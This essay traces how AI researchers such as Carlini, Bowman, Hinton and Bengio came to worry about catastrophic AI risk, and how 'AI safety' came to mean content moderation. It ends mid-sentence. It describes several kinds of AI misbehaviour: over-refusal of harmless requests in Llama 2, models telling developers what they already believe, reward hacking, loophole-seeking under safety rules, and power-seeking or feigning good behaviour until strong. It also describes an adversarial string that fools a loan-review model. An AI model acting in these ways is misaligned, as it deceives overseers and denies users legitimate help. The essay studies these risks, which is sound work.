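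Carlini (2025) recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that in 2019 he first encountered a serious argument that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. OpenAI had just built GPT-2, an early language model, and invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss its implications. Carlini went as Google's representative because he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable and wanted to argue against it. He now thinks he was right that GPT-2 was harmless but wrong about why, since it was only too incompetent to do damage, and that the people who worried about its successors had a point.

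Carlini is relying on memory, and he presents the essay as a message to his past self, which gives him a reason to sharpen the contrast. But the dinner was a specific event with other people present, so his account is easier to check than a vague memory of having once been calm. He also writes, "I was not worried five years ago". By then he had been working on attacks against machine learning for several years, and that work alone had not made him worry.

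He was also sceptical about what language models could do. The blogger rob137 (2026) quotes another of Carlini's essays from March 2025, in which he recalls being fairly certain that a system trained to predict the next word would never build an internal picture of the world. When a model with 540 billion parameters explained jokes, he thought it was cute and wanted to hear about it again when it could do something useful. He later concludes, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind."

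Carlini went from certain to uncertain about how capable models would become. Willison (2025), in *19th March 2025*, quotes him as saying that he wouldn't be surprised if models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if they improved only in ordinary ways. In his November essay, he still thought both futures were plausible. As evidence of rapid progress, he noted that the best models' scores on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry had risen from 55 to 92 per cent in about a year. He warned that a good test for people may be a poor one for models, but thought the trend was still informative.

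His years in robustness had taught him that researchers had made little progress in defending models against deliberate attacks. This hardly mattered when the attacks targeted image classifiers. He had given many talks about an altered photograph of a cat that a model labels as guacamole, and by November 2025 he admitted that nobody, himself included, really cared about that problem.

The same weakness matters more once a model can act. Carlini imagines a bank that uses a language model to review applications for business loans. Somebody finds a string of odd characters that makes the model approve obviously fraudulent applications, and several hundred people use it to borrow a few million dollars each. A human reviewer would notice that the string was nonsense. Carlini already knew from his knowledge of attacks that models are easy to fool, but his argument also depends on people trusting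 them with something valuable, which became convincing only as models improved.

### Did a new employer change his mind?

Carlini's worry is unlikely to come mainly from working at Anthropic, although the company talks about catastrophic risk more than most do. On 5 March, he announced in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he would leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in the week between the two jobs and published it on 17 March. However, while deciding whether to join, he had already spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and those conversations may have influenced him.

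His reasons for moving had little to do with extinction. He thought researchers should openly publish what they learned about security flaws, and getting papers approved at DeepMind had become much harder. He considered starting a security non-profit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic because he could influence models before their release, preferred technical work to supervising others, and could easily leave if it went badly. In the same announcement, he said he did not expect full artificial general intelligence in the next two or three years, though he was very unsure.

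Carlini, a robustness researcher, moved from Google to Anthropic in 2025. His own explanation points to a dispute about publishing, so the move does not by itself show that he had come to fear extinction. He planned to stay for a year but was still there in April 2026, when Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) covered his work on using AI to find and exploit software flaws.

### How worried is Carlini about extinction?

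Most of *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* is about other dangers. Carlini expects companies, governments and criminals to use language models because they are cheap and never refuse on moral grounds. For example, a person needs hours or days to research a victim well enough to write a convincing fraudulent email, so criminals do this only for rich targets. With a model, they could do it for everyone at almost no cost. He makes similar arguments about surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power. He sees at least a 10 per cent chance that American unemployment will exceed 10 per cent within five years if nobody intervenes.

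He concentrates on these harms because he thinks extinction is less likely and would come later. A system able to kill everyone would have to be very capable and act without human oversight, and somewhat weaker systems would already have caused serious trouble.

This argument sets a ceiling on the risk of extinction without saying how large it is. If extinction can happen only after the other harms, it can't be more likely than they are:

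P(extinction) ≤ P(other serious harms)

Carlini's ranking is compatible with a great deal of worry about extinction or with almost none. If the other harms are 80 per cent likely, the argument holds equally well whether the chance of extinction is 40 per cent or one in a million.

Carlini also explains how his reasoning could fail. It assumes a "slow takeoff", in which years pass between the first generally capable models and systems that are superhuman at enough tasks to threaten humanity. If a model could rewrite its own code and improve itself within days, which Carlini thinks is unlikely, people would have no time to learn from smaller disasters. Even with a slow takeoff, society might get used to the smaller harms, or courts and legislators might take too long to respond. He writes of the extinction that could follow, "I do not dismiss the possibility of this happening out of hand."

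By November 2025, Nicholas Carlini was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. Two or three years earlier, he had spent nearly all his time on topics such as adversarial examples and stealing models. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the written version of a talk to language model researchers, he urged them not to dismiss the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* just because it sounds like fiction, though he still mostly disagreed with the book. He found *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, coherent but quite unlikely.

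He considers it an open question whether anyone will build a machine that is superhuman at everything, and he probably agrees that such a machine "might cause existential harm". Someone who holds both opinions must accept some risk of extinction, but it could be quite small. If there were a 20 per cent chance of someone building the machine and a 5 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction, the overall risk would be 1 per cent.

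Carlini therefore seems to have moved from no concern to mild concern about catastrophe and strong concern about lesser harms. His new research still resembles his old research. It includes measuring how well models can automate attacks and preventing jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological weapon. He doesn't work on models that pursue harmful goals of their own, and says he doesn't know how to study that problem effectively. Hobbhahn had noticed that academics in Tübingen who accepted the case for safety also usually looked for a problem close to their existing work.

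Carlini tells readers that he would benefit financially if language models succeed, and that they should consider this when reading his opinion. As a safety researcher at an AI company, he has some reason both to play down the harm and to emphasise the danger his job exists to reduce. His account of 2019 deserves more trust because it makes him look wrong and doesn't flatter anyone else.

### Samuel Bowman's worry came before his safety work

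Samuel Bowman started in a subject with no obvious connection to safety. He earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2016 for work on early neural network models for text, according to the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*. In Stanford's *Podcast episode*, he recalls getting interested in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best dataset he could find was more than a decade old and had about a hundred examples, far too few to train a neural network from scratch.

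By October 2021, Bowman was worried enough about AI risk to try to interest his colleagues in it, though indirectly. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that language researchers had reacted to hype by understating what their systems could do. He warned that false claims about the technology's limits would damage researchers' credibility and make present harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, harder to address. They would also leave people less prepared for the "potentially enormous impacts of more distant future advances", which is the closest the paper's abstract comes to mentioning catastrophe.

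Bowman was more open about his purpose on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, where he described the paper as an attempt to introduce mainstream language researchers to concerns about AI risk. He admitted that its argument took a "slightly odd" route to those concerns. At conferences, he had found that most active researchers either didn't know the arguments about AI risk or saw no connection with their own work. Anyone who judged his beliefs by the abstract alone would probably have missed his main purpose. Other engineering papers may have had similar purposes, but few authors stated them so openly.

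Bowman gave his full reasons for taking catastrophic risk seriously when he started the NYU Alignment Research Group, which he led from 2022 to 2024. His main reason was the speed of progress. AI systems had matched people on most of the language tests that researchers considered credible in 2018 or 2019, at a rate that shocked both him and professional forecasters. Researchers were also making progress by accident. GPT-3 turned out to be good at solving problems step by step in writing, though nobody had designed it to do so. He thought another decade at this pace could plausibly produce human-like performance in most language use, reasoning and planning.

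He then made the same instrumental argument that Gates was making to researchers around that time, and added an example of deception from language models. Suppose people train a model to be truthful by rewarding answers that they judge to be true. A simple model may learn to give true answers, but one that understands its situation may instead learn to give answers that match what its developers already believe, which earns the same reward as long as the developers are right. The models of 2022 did not yet understand their situation well enough to do this, so researchers could not easily study the problem with ordinary experiments.

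Effective altruists also influenced him. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate to effective charities, had inspired him to give money to charities unconnected with AI. This put him in touch with effective altruists, who he said "got some of these ideas on my radar". He maintained that the ideas were not unique to that community and that people could arrive at them in different ways.

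The order of events is fairly clear. Contact with effective altruists and rapid progress in language models came first, followed by Bowman's 2021 paper and then his alignment group. He announced the group during a sabbatical at Anthropic, but his worry was already on record. ChatGPT can't explain the worry either, since OpenAI released it a year after the paper. Bowman changed his mind during a career in mainstream machine learning and took up safety work as a result, whereas the engineering-first account has the work coming before the worry.

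In the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, Bowman uses engineering problems to explain why he cares about existential safety. He expects companies to use AI in increasingly high-stakes settings even if nobody has shown that it is robust, with "potentially catastrophic accidents" as a result. He also thinks future systems may share components with current ones, so flaws found now could matter later. Amodei and colleagues had worked from much the same assumption in 2016.

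Bowman signed the 2023 statement, and in September 2026 he was doing technical safety work at Anthropic while on long-term leave from New York University. David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, machine learning researchers at the University of Toronto, also signed, and Grosse listed Anthropic as a second employer. It isn't clear from their signatures alone whether they followed a path like Bowman's.

### Why doubters are harder to find

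Any collection of public statements probably under-represents researchers who worked on safety problems and remained unconvinced of catastrophic risk. Worried researchers could sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, but a robustness researcher who thinks extinction is far-fetched has no equivalent statement to sign and little reason to write an essay about it. In the table of grant recipients, a doubter would therefore look the same as someone who never saw the statement or was too busy to reply.

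Carlini is the best-documented example of both a change of mind and continuing doubt. He came to take AI risk seriously but still thinks the book by Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly wrong. Schneier's doubts are on record only because he signed a statement and then explained what he had meant.

Others want to work on something else. After Carlini's 2025 talk at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, a cryptographer who wanted to work on his "nicely scoped math proofs" asked why Carlini was trying to recruit people who hadn't caused the problem. Carlini admitted that he had no great counterargument. But he thought language model researchers had caused the problem and should help fix it. By his count, about 80 per cent of the papers at their 2025 conference were about making the models better, and 10 to 20 per cent had something to do with safety, depending on how generous he was.

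Carlini also writes "if-then" statements that set out in advance what would change his mind, and he suggests that others do the same. For example, he might support freely releasing language models as long as they can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A sceptic can write such a statement without conceding that the condition will ever come true. If it does, she has already decided how to respond, and anyone studying her opinions has a dated record of what she believed beforehand.

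## Why did senior deep learning researchers voice extinction concern in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are far more famous than Carlini or Bowman, warned that AI might wipe out humanity. They had spent decades making neural networks work better. Neither had entered AI safety through an engineering problem such as robustness, so their cases can't show directly whether working on such problems leads people to fear catastrophe. But whatever changed their minds could also have affected researchers who did enter that way, and might explain some of the apparent converts.

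### Two letters and a resignation

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Bengio signed it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the earliest signatories, reports that more than 50,000 people signed in under two months.

In March 2023, while Hinton was a vice-president at Google, CBS News asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. He replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). He left Google at the beginning of May and then spoke much more openly. In an interview on the day the news broke, he gave three reasons for leaving (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). He was 75 and found the technical work harder, he wanted to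 praise Google's caution without seeming biased, and he thought anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent. His resignation was therefore only partly a protest about danger, and his answer to CBS shows that he had at least begun to worry before he resigned.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft signed,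 but Meta's leaders did not. Yann LeCun, a former student and collaborator of Hinton's, ran AI research at Meta.

### Many who signed the pause letter feared something else

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter in the spring of 2023. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in interviews. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but that the letter would get attention.

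The signatories shared a feeling that companies were moving too fast. Their worries included fake news, fraud, job losses and the power of a few companies. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or would alert regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of poorly understood systems "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run that way.

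One interviewee, Joe Kwon, studied how to make models behave as expected in novel situations, which is close to out-of-distribution research. Another, James Koppel, came from programming tools and was the most worried about extinction. He thought even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Struckman and Kupiec describe the two men's priorities as wildly different. Two people are too few to generalize from, but Kwon's engineering route into safety evidently didn't lead him to Koppel's view.

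Barto's reasons for signing the extinction statement are less clear. In April he told Struckman that an AI will optimise the objective you gave it, which may not be what you wanted, and that civil engineers don't build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out. The first point describes reward hacking, which he had already covered in the last section of his textbook. He signed the statement a month later. He may have connected reward hacking with extinction long before, or he may have signed for the engineering reasons alone.

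The study is a course project without peer review, and it gives no count of how many people held each worry. Three quarters of the people the students emailed did not contribute, and some who did were professors of subjects such as psychiatry. The study can't establish what share of signatories feared extinction, but it does show that signing didn't necessarily mean fearing it. Bruce Schneier's second thoughts about the May statement showed the same thing. Hinton and Bengio are more informative because they explained themselves at length.

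### Hinton already doubted that people could control a smarter machine

When Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its murderous computer was a neural network, because few people then thought the technology promising. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, writes that Hinton thought his research might come to fruition a century later, after his death.

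The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) is a better record of Hinton's earlier views. It reports a conversation between him and Nick Bostrom that a reporter overheard at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He called himself "hopeless" about it, but his fear was that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, apart from babies, whose mothers are biologically wired to respond to them.

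Hinton gave Lazarus almost the same answer in 2023, again using the example of a mother and baby. He had therefore accepted a central part of the argument about catastrophe at least eight years before he publicly warned of it. He told Lazarus, "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat", which he could do because he thought it was far off.

By May 2023 he had told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He told Lazarus that many people now expected this in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He at first declined to put a number on the chance of extinction. When Lazarus pressed him, he offered 50 per cent, on the principle that someone who knows almost nothing about two alternatives should treat them as equally likely. That figure is a statement of ignorance more than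 an estimate, since the same principle would give 33 per cent if there were three alternatives (extinction, survival under human control and survival under machine control).

### Why a joke alarmed him

Hinton says that PaLM, a large language model at Google that could explain why a joke was funny, helped change his mind. He had a similar experience with ChatGPT. According to Rothman, Hinton had written to Fox News that "Fox News is an oxy moron", with a space in the middle, and ChatGPT worked out that the space turned the insult into a pun on the drug OxyContin. Hinton argues that a system can't predict the next word really well without understanding what people are saying.

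The demonstration alone can't explain why Hinton became alarmed, because Carlini had seen what was almost certainly the same ability in the same model without alarm.

Hinton also came to think that neural networks might learn better than brains, because the networks can be copied. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better and that neural networks were feeble imitations.

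A brain stores what it knows in the strengths of about 100 trillion connections. Nobody can copy them into another brain, because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the pupil has to adjust her own connections until she can produce similar sentences. A digital network stores its knowledge as a list of numbers, which any machine running the same network can use. A thousand copies can therefore study different material and pool the changes to their numbers, so that each learns from what all of them read. Hinton's example of such learning is a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. The knowledge also survives the destruction of any one machine.

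The difference in speed is enormous. Bengio, who uses the same argument, puts the rate of human speech at 39 bits a second. PaLM has 540 billion adjustable numbers. If each takes up 16 bits, reading them aloud at that rate would take about 7,000 years:

540 billion × 16 ÷ 39 ≈ 220 billion seconds

The calculation slightly overstates the machines' advantage, since a good teacher doesn't need to pass on every connection in her head. Programmers could already copy networks in the 1980s, and Hinton had known about this advantage for most of his career. It didn't matter while the networks had so little worth copying, but the language models gave him a reason to take it seriously.

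Better learning doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also relies on the instrumental argument that Gates had put to researchers in 2022. He expects people to let AI systems set their own sub-goals because this makes the systems more efficient. He compares a system that seeks control to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon to make its mother pick it up. He also suggests that advanced AIs could evolve. If several could copy themselves, the one that made the most copies would displace the others, and being kind to people might not help it do so.

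The change in Hinton's view is easiest to see as a product of two numbers:

P(disaster this century) = P(smarter-than-human AI this century) × P(disaster, given such AI)

Suppose someone keeps the second number at 20 per cent but raises the first from 10 to 90 per cent. The product rises from 2 to 18 per cent, though she hasn't changed her mind about whether people could control such a machine. Hinton's view seems to have changed mostly in this way.

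Hinton has remained alarmed and has looked for solutions. In August 2025 he proposed giving advanced AIs something like maternal instincts. The proposal builds on a remark he made in 2015, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with the one exception of a baby and its mother.

### Bengio knew the arguments and carried on

Bengio seems to have had more contact with the argument about catastrophe than Hinton did. Both signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio dates his interest in the topic to about a decade before 2023. He also read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on how people might lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. David Krueger, who trained in Montreal, where Bengio works, co-wrote *ARCHES*, the 2020 research agenda on existential safety.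 Bengio thanks Krueger for help with the essay explaining his own change of mind.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but didn't digest what it meant for him or his career, partly because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were also so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected future AI to work quite differently from the AI of the time, so he thought nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He also expected society to enjoy great benefits long before any danger arrived.

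For years, by his own account, he thought it was good that some people studied AI safety and was "quite content" to continue with his own research.

For years, Bengio worked on the near-term harms AI might cause while still regarding extinction as a distant matter. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022, and worked on biases that could lead to discrimination. None of this work was on robustness or reward design.

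Yoshua Bengio's view changed in stages over about six months. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly by adding computing power and data. He also had a new method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

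He signed the pause letter during this period. He first cites the risk of misuse, in which someone cheaply adapts a language model to attack democracy or public safety, and then the loss of control over autonomous systems. He then describes reading more about AI safety and concluding that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. If the essay follows the order of events, he became alarmed before he studied the field's technical literature.

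In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio put the emotional side first. He had read books and talked to people about the danger, but he did not take it seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. The two accounts fit together, because a machine ten years away threatens a 20-month-old grandchild far more than one a century away.

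In his 2023 essay, Bengio also suggests that researchers disagree because people want to believe their work does good, so they push away the thought that it might do great harm or settle for whatever argument reassures them. Steinhardt suggested the same thing about AI scientists to Muehlhauser in 2014, and Bengio applies it to himself. This plausibly explains his own delay, but it explains the wider disagreement less well, because he and Hinton had as much invested in deep learning as anyone who stayed calm. Bengio concedes that he may still be biased.

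He finds a more useful distinction in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi discussed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent. Fermi thought caution meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Two AI researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could differ in the same way, so that only one would sign a statement about it.

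### From replies to critics to a paper on an intelligence explosion

By July 2024 Bengio had debated the subject many times, often with LeCun. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers about a dozen objections, several of which Gates had heard from researchers in 2022.

Bengio answers people who expect companies to build only well-behaved AI with an argument about instructions. Suppose people give a system a goal G and a safety rule S, written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach G while respecting every reading of S, the rule works. If it can't, it will search for a reading of S that allows it to reach G, as lawyers search a tax code for loopholes, and a more capable system will search better. A robot that covers its camera to avoid seeing dirt does the same thing on a small scale, so Bengio had reached one of the five problems in *Concrete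 Problems in AI Safety* through a different argument.

Others compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however tiny. Bengio answers that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5 per cent chance, which is not tiny. That is a fair reply, although many respondents may have had no settled view. He also argues more generally that, with so much at stake, people who say there is nothing to worry about should supply strong evidence. A sceptic can fairly object that this rule would favour caution about almost any technology for which someone can imagine a fatal outcome. Bengio's case withstands this objection only if one accepts that advanced AI could plausibly arrive soon and that nobody can yet control it.

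He also uses Hinton's point about copying. An AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which would immediately multiply the research workforce and might take AI from human level to far beyond it within months.

Hinton and Bengio helped write a September 2026 paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The Brazilian magazine Exame describes what is probably the same paper in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). More than 20 researchers wrote the paper, and they note that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be near the early end of the range Bengio gave in 2023.

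Bengio's main research now aims to build a remedy he calls Scientist AI, which would explain the world and predict the consequences of actions without having goals of its own. It could block dangerous actions by other AIs, because predicting that an action will hurt someone doesn't require having goals. In the 2025 talk he said extinction was possible but its probability was unknown.

### LeCun saw the same models and stayed calm

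LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He signed the same 2015 letter and watched the same language models improve, but still thinks fears of extinction are misplaced.

One of LeCun's reasons concerns motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, which shaped humans as social animals competing for rank. They concluded that machines, which did not evolve, won't want power unless someone builds that wish into them. Hinton and Bengio answer that a machine could seek power without such a wish if power helps with whatever it was told to do. Hinton has also described AIs competing to copy themselves, and that competition would give machines the evolutionary history that Zador and LeCun say they lack.

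LeCun also doubts that language models are close to human intelligence. He argues that because they learn from text, they lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that even animals have. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports that he still calls them "not a viable path". He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach, so he now has a commercial interest in being right.

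LeCun's third reason not to worry is that safety is part of ordinary engineering. Nobody could have made jet engines safe before inventing them, and he expects engineers to make advanced AI safe as they work out how to build it. Bengio held a very similar view until 2022. For many of the researchers Gates interviewed, too, seeing safety as an engineering problem was a reason not to worry.

### Three explanations

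Hinton and Bengio might have spoken out because language models surprised them, because they finally came to accept arguments they had known for years, or because framing AI safety as an engineering problem had made the subject respectable. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence from these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at language models | Expected dates move closer soon after a particular system appears, and researchers whom it doesn't impress stay calm | Both men's dates moved in this way, and LeCun stayed calm |
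| Long exposure to the arguments | Worry grows gradually before 2023, or surprised researchers who knew the arguments worry more than surprised ones who didn't | Both men knew the arguments for years with little effect; nobody has made the comparison |
| Engineering framing | Private worry before 2023 that they kept quiet, or credit to technical safety research for changing their minds | Hinton spoke freely in 2015, and both credit language models |

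Surprise is the best-supported explanation. Hinton gave his estimate in 2015, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his later account, and Bengio described a similar change within months of it happening. Others said much the same at the time. Roger Grosse, Hinton's colleague at Toronto and another signatory of the May statement, told the New Statesman that for most of his 17-year career it had "hardly even made sense to talk about human-level AI".

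But surprise can't be the whole explanation. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved more than a decade closer, but their median estimate of the risk did not change. The typical conference author was surprised but no more worried. Hinton and Bengio may have reacted more strongly because they already accepted, or at least understood, the argument that a machine smarter than people would be hard to control. Their long exposure to that argument would then have had little effect while AI seemed distant, but made a shorter timeline enough to frighten them. One could test this by asking surprised researchers what they had read before ChatGPT, and checking whether those who knew the arguments became more worried than those who didn't.

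The explanation with the least support is that the engineering framing made a hidden worry respectable. If it had, there should be some sign of the worry before 2023, in letters or in colleagues' memories. The available evidence points the other way. Hinton told Bostrom and a journalist that political systems would use AI for terror and that a smarter machine might be uncontrollable, which does not suggest he was protecting his reputation. The self-censorship he mentioned in 2023 concerned his employer. Bengio says he looked away from the danger, which is different from hiding a fear of it.

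The framing may still have helped indirectly. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's finding that sceptics and believers among prominent AI researchers agreed on roughly one thing, that a few bright people should start on the problem. That agreement kept the subject acceptable to people like Bengio, who could approve of safety research for years without feeling that it concerned him. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the organisation that collected the signatures in May 2023, had built his reputation among machine learning researchers on robustness and out-of-distribution detection. Some professors may have signed because they knew his papers, though nobody has asked them.

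## How did "AI safety" come to mean preventing harmful content?

In July 2023, less than two months after Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. The technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), has a long section on safety. Meta first tested whether the models repeated common falsehoods, wrote hateful or rude text, or changed their tone depending on the social group they were writing about. It then trained the chatbot versions not to help with crimes such as theft and terrorism, produce hateful or harmful material such as encouragement of eating disorders, or give unqualified medical, financial or legal advice.

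Two years earlier, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) had described AI safety as a young field that formed around the worry that AI systems could endanger people and society at large. According to the paper, many of the field's promoters feared that AI would grow beyond their control. That meaning survived, but companies that built chatbots increasingly used "safety" to mean preventing harmful content.

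The new meaning also differs from the engineering framing of 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that fails by doing something its owner didn't want, such as breaking a vase. A chatbot that writes a persuasive scam email does what its user wanted, but its developer considers that a failure.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

In refusal training, people write requests that might prompt a harmful answer, along with the answers they would prefer, and the model learns to imitate those answers. People also compare several of the model's answers and choose the safest, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The first model then answers difficult requests and learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

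Before this training, an early version of Llama 2 wrote an email from a supposed robbery victim who needed $10,000. Afterwards, it declined and called such emails unethical. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Meta found that this happened on about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, but much more often on ones that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of toffee. In another example, the model refused to write a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked.

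### Counting the categories

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a separate model that labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, and Llama Guard flags the reply as criminal planning.

Llama Guard had six unsafe categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Biological and chemical weapons shared a category with guns, which accounted for 166 of the 6,769 unsafe requests, or about 2.5 per cent, in the data that Inan and colleagues collected. A later version had 11 categories, listed in *R-Judge* (2024), including a separate one for "indiscriminate weapons".

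All 11 also appear in the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry association that develops standard tests for AI. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present its safety benchmark, which has 12 categories of hazard:

| Group | Categories | About mass-casualty weapons | About loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons | 1 | 0 |
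| Non-physical | Intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on context | Specialised advice, sexual content | 0 | 0 |

All 12 categories concern what a chatbot writes in reply to a person. One is about weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and none is about an AI that escapes human control. This count slightly understates the attention to large disasters, because "violent crimes" includes terrorism and genocide, and "non-violent crimes" includes hacking. But the official test has 1,000 prompts for each category, so defamation gets as many as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons combined.

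Even with a category for loss of control, the test couldn't detect it very well, because each trial consists of one request and one reply, and a group of language models judges whether the reply breaks the rules. An AI that behaves well until it has enough power would pass the test, and this is the case that worried Yudkowsky and colleagues in 2010.

Even for ordinary harms, the rules are more about what a reply says than about its consequences. A reply that gives medical advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, and graders are told to ignore whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug could therefore pass because it adds a warning to consult a doctor, while one that gives the right dose could fail for leaving the warning out. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

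Other benchmarks divide the subject more finely. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 44 categories, five of them for unqualified advice. It draws partly on developers' own policies, so "safe" here partly means "within the company's rules". Developers disagreed about what their models should refuse. GPT-4 answered most requests for advice on adult content, for example, while Google's and Anthropic's models refused most of them.

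### Why companies moved this way

Chatbots had embarrassed their makers for years. In March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Neither incident risked a catastrophe, but both made headlines, and a company about to offer a chatbot to millions of customers had an obvious reason to prevent similar incidents.

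Harmful content was also easy to measure. A company can send a model several thousand requests, count the bad replies, retrain it and count again. In 2023 nobody could run a comparable test for whether a future system would resist being switched off. Robustness researchers had similarly favoured small changes to images because progress on them was easy to score.

Companies that ran social networks and other online services already employed trust-and-safety staff, who wrote rules about hate speech, self-harm and fraud and decided which posts broke them. The new work borrowed from theirs. Inan and colleagues called existing tools for moderating online content a reasonable starting point but found them inadequate for chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a working group spent ten weeks on an early version of the MLCommons taxonomy. The group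 reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and at least ten sets of community guidelines from trust-and-safety organisations, so its list would naturally resemble the rules of a social network.

These explanations fit the documents and the timing, but they are partly inference. Legal risk probably mattered too, since a company can be sued over defamation, copyright or bad medical advice.

### When a better model looks like a safer one

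If companies report safety as a score, they have a reason to choose tests that their models will pass. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. Most of the team, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety.

They began with 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and ran 26 chatbots through them. Models that do well on one such test usually do well on the others. The team used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that best captured the differences between models:

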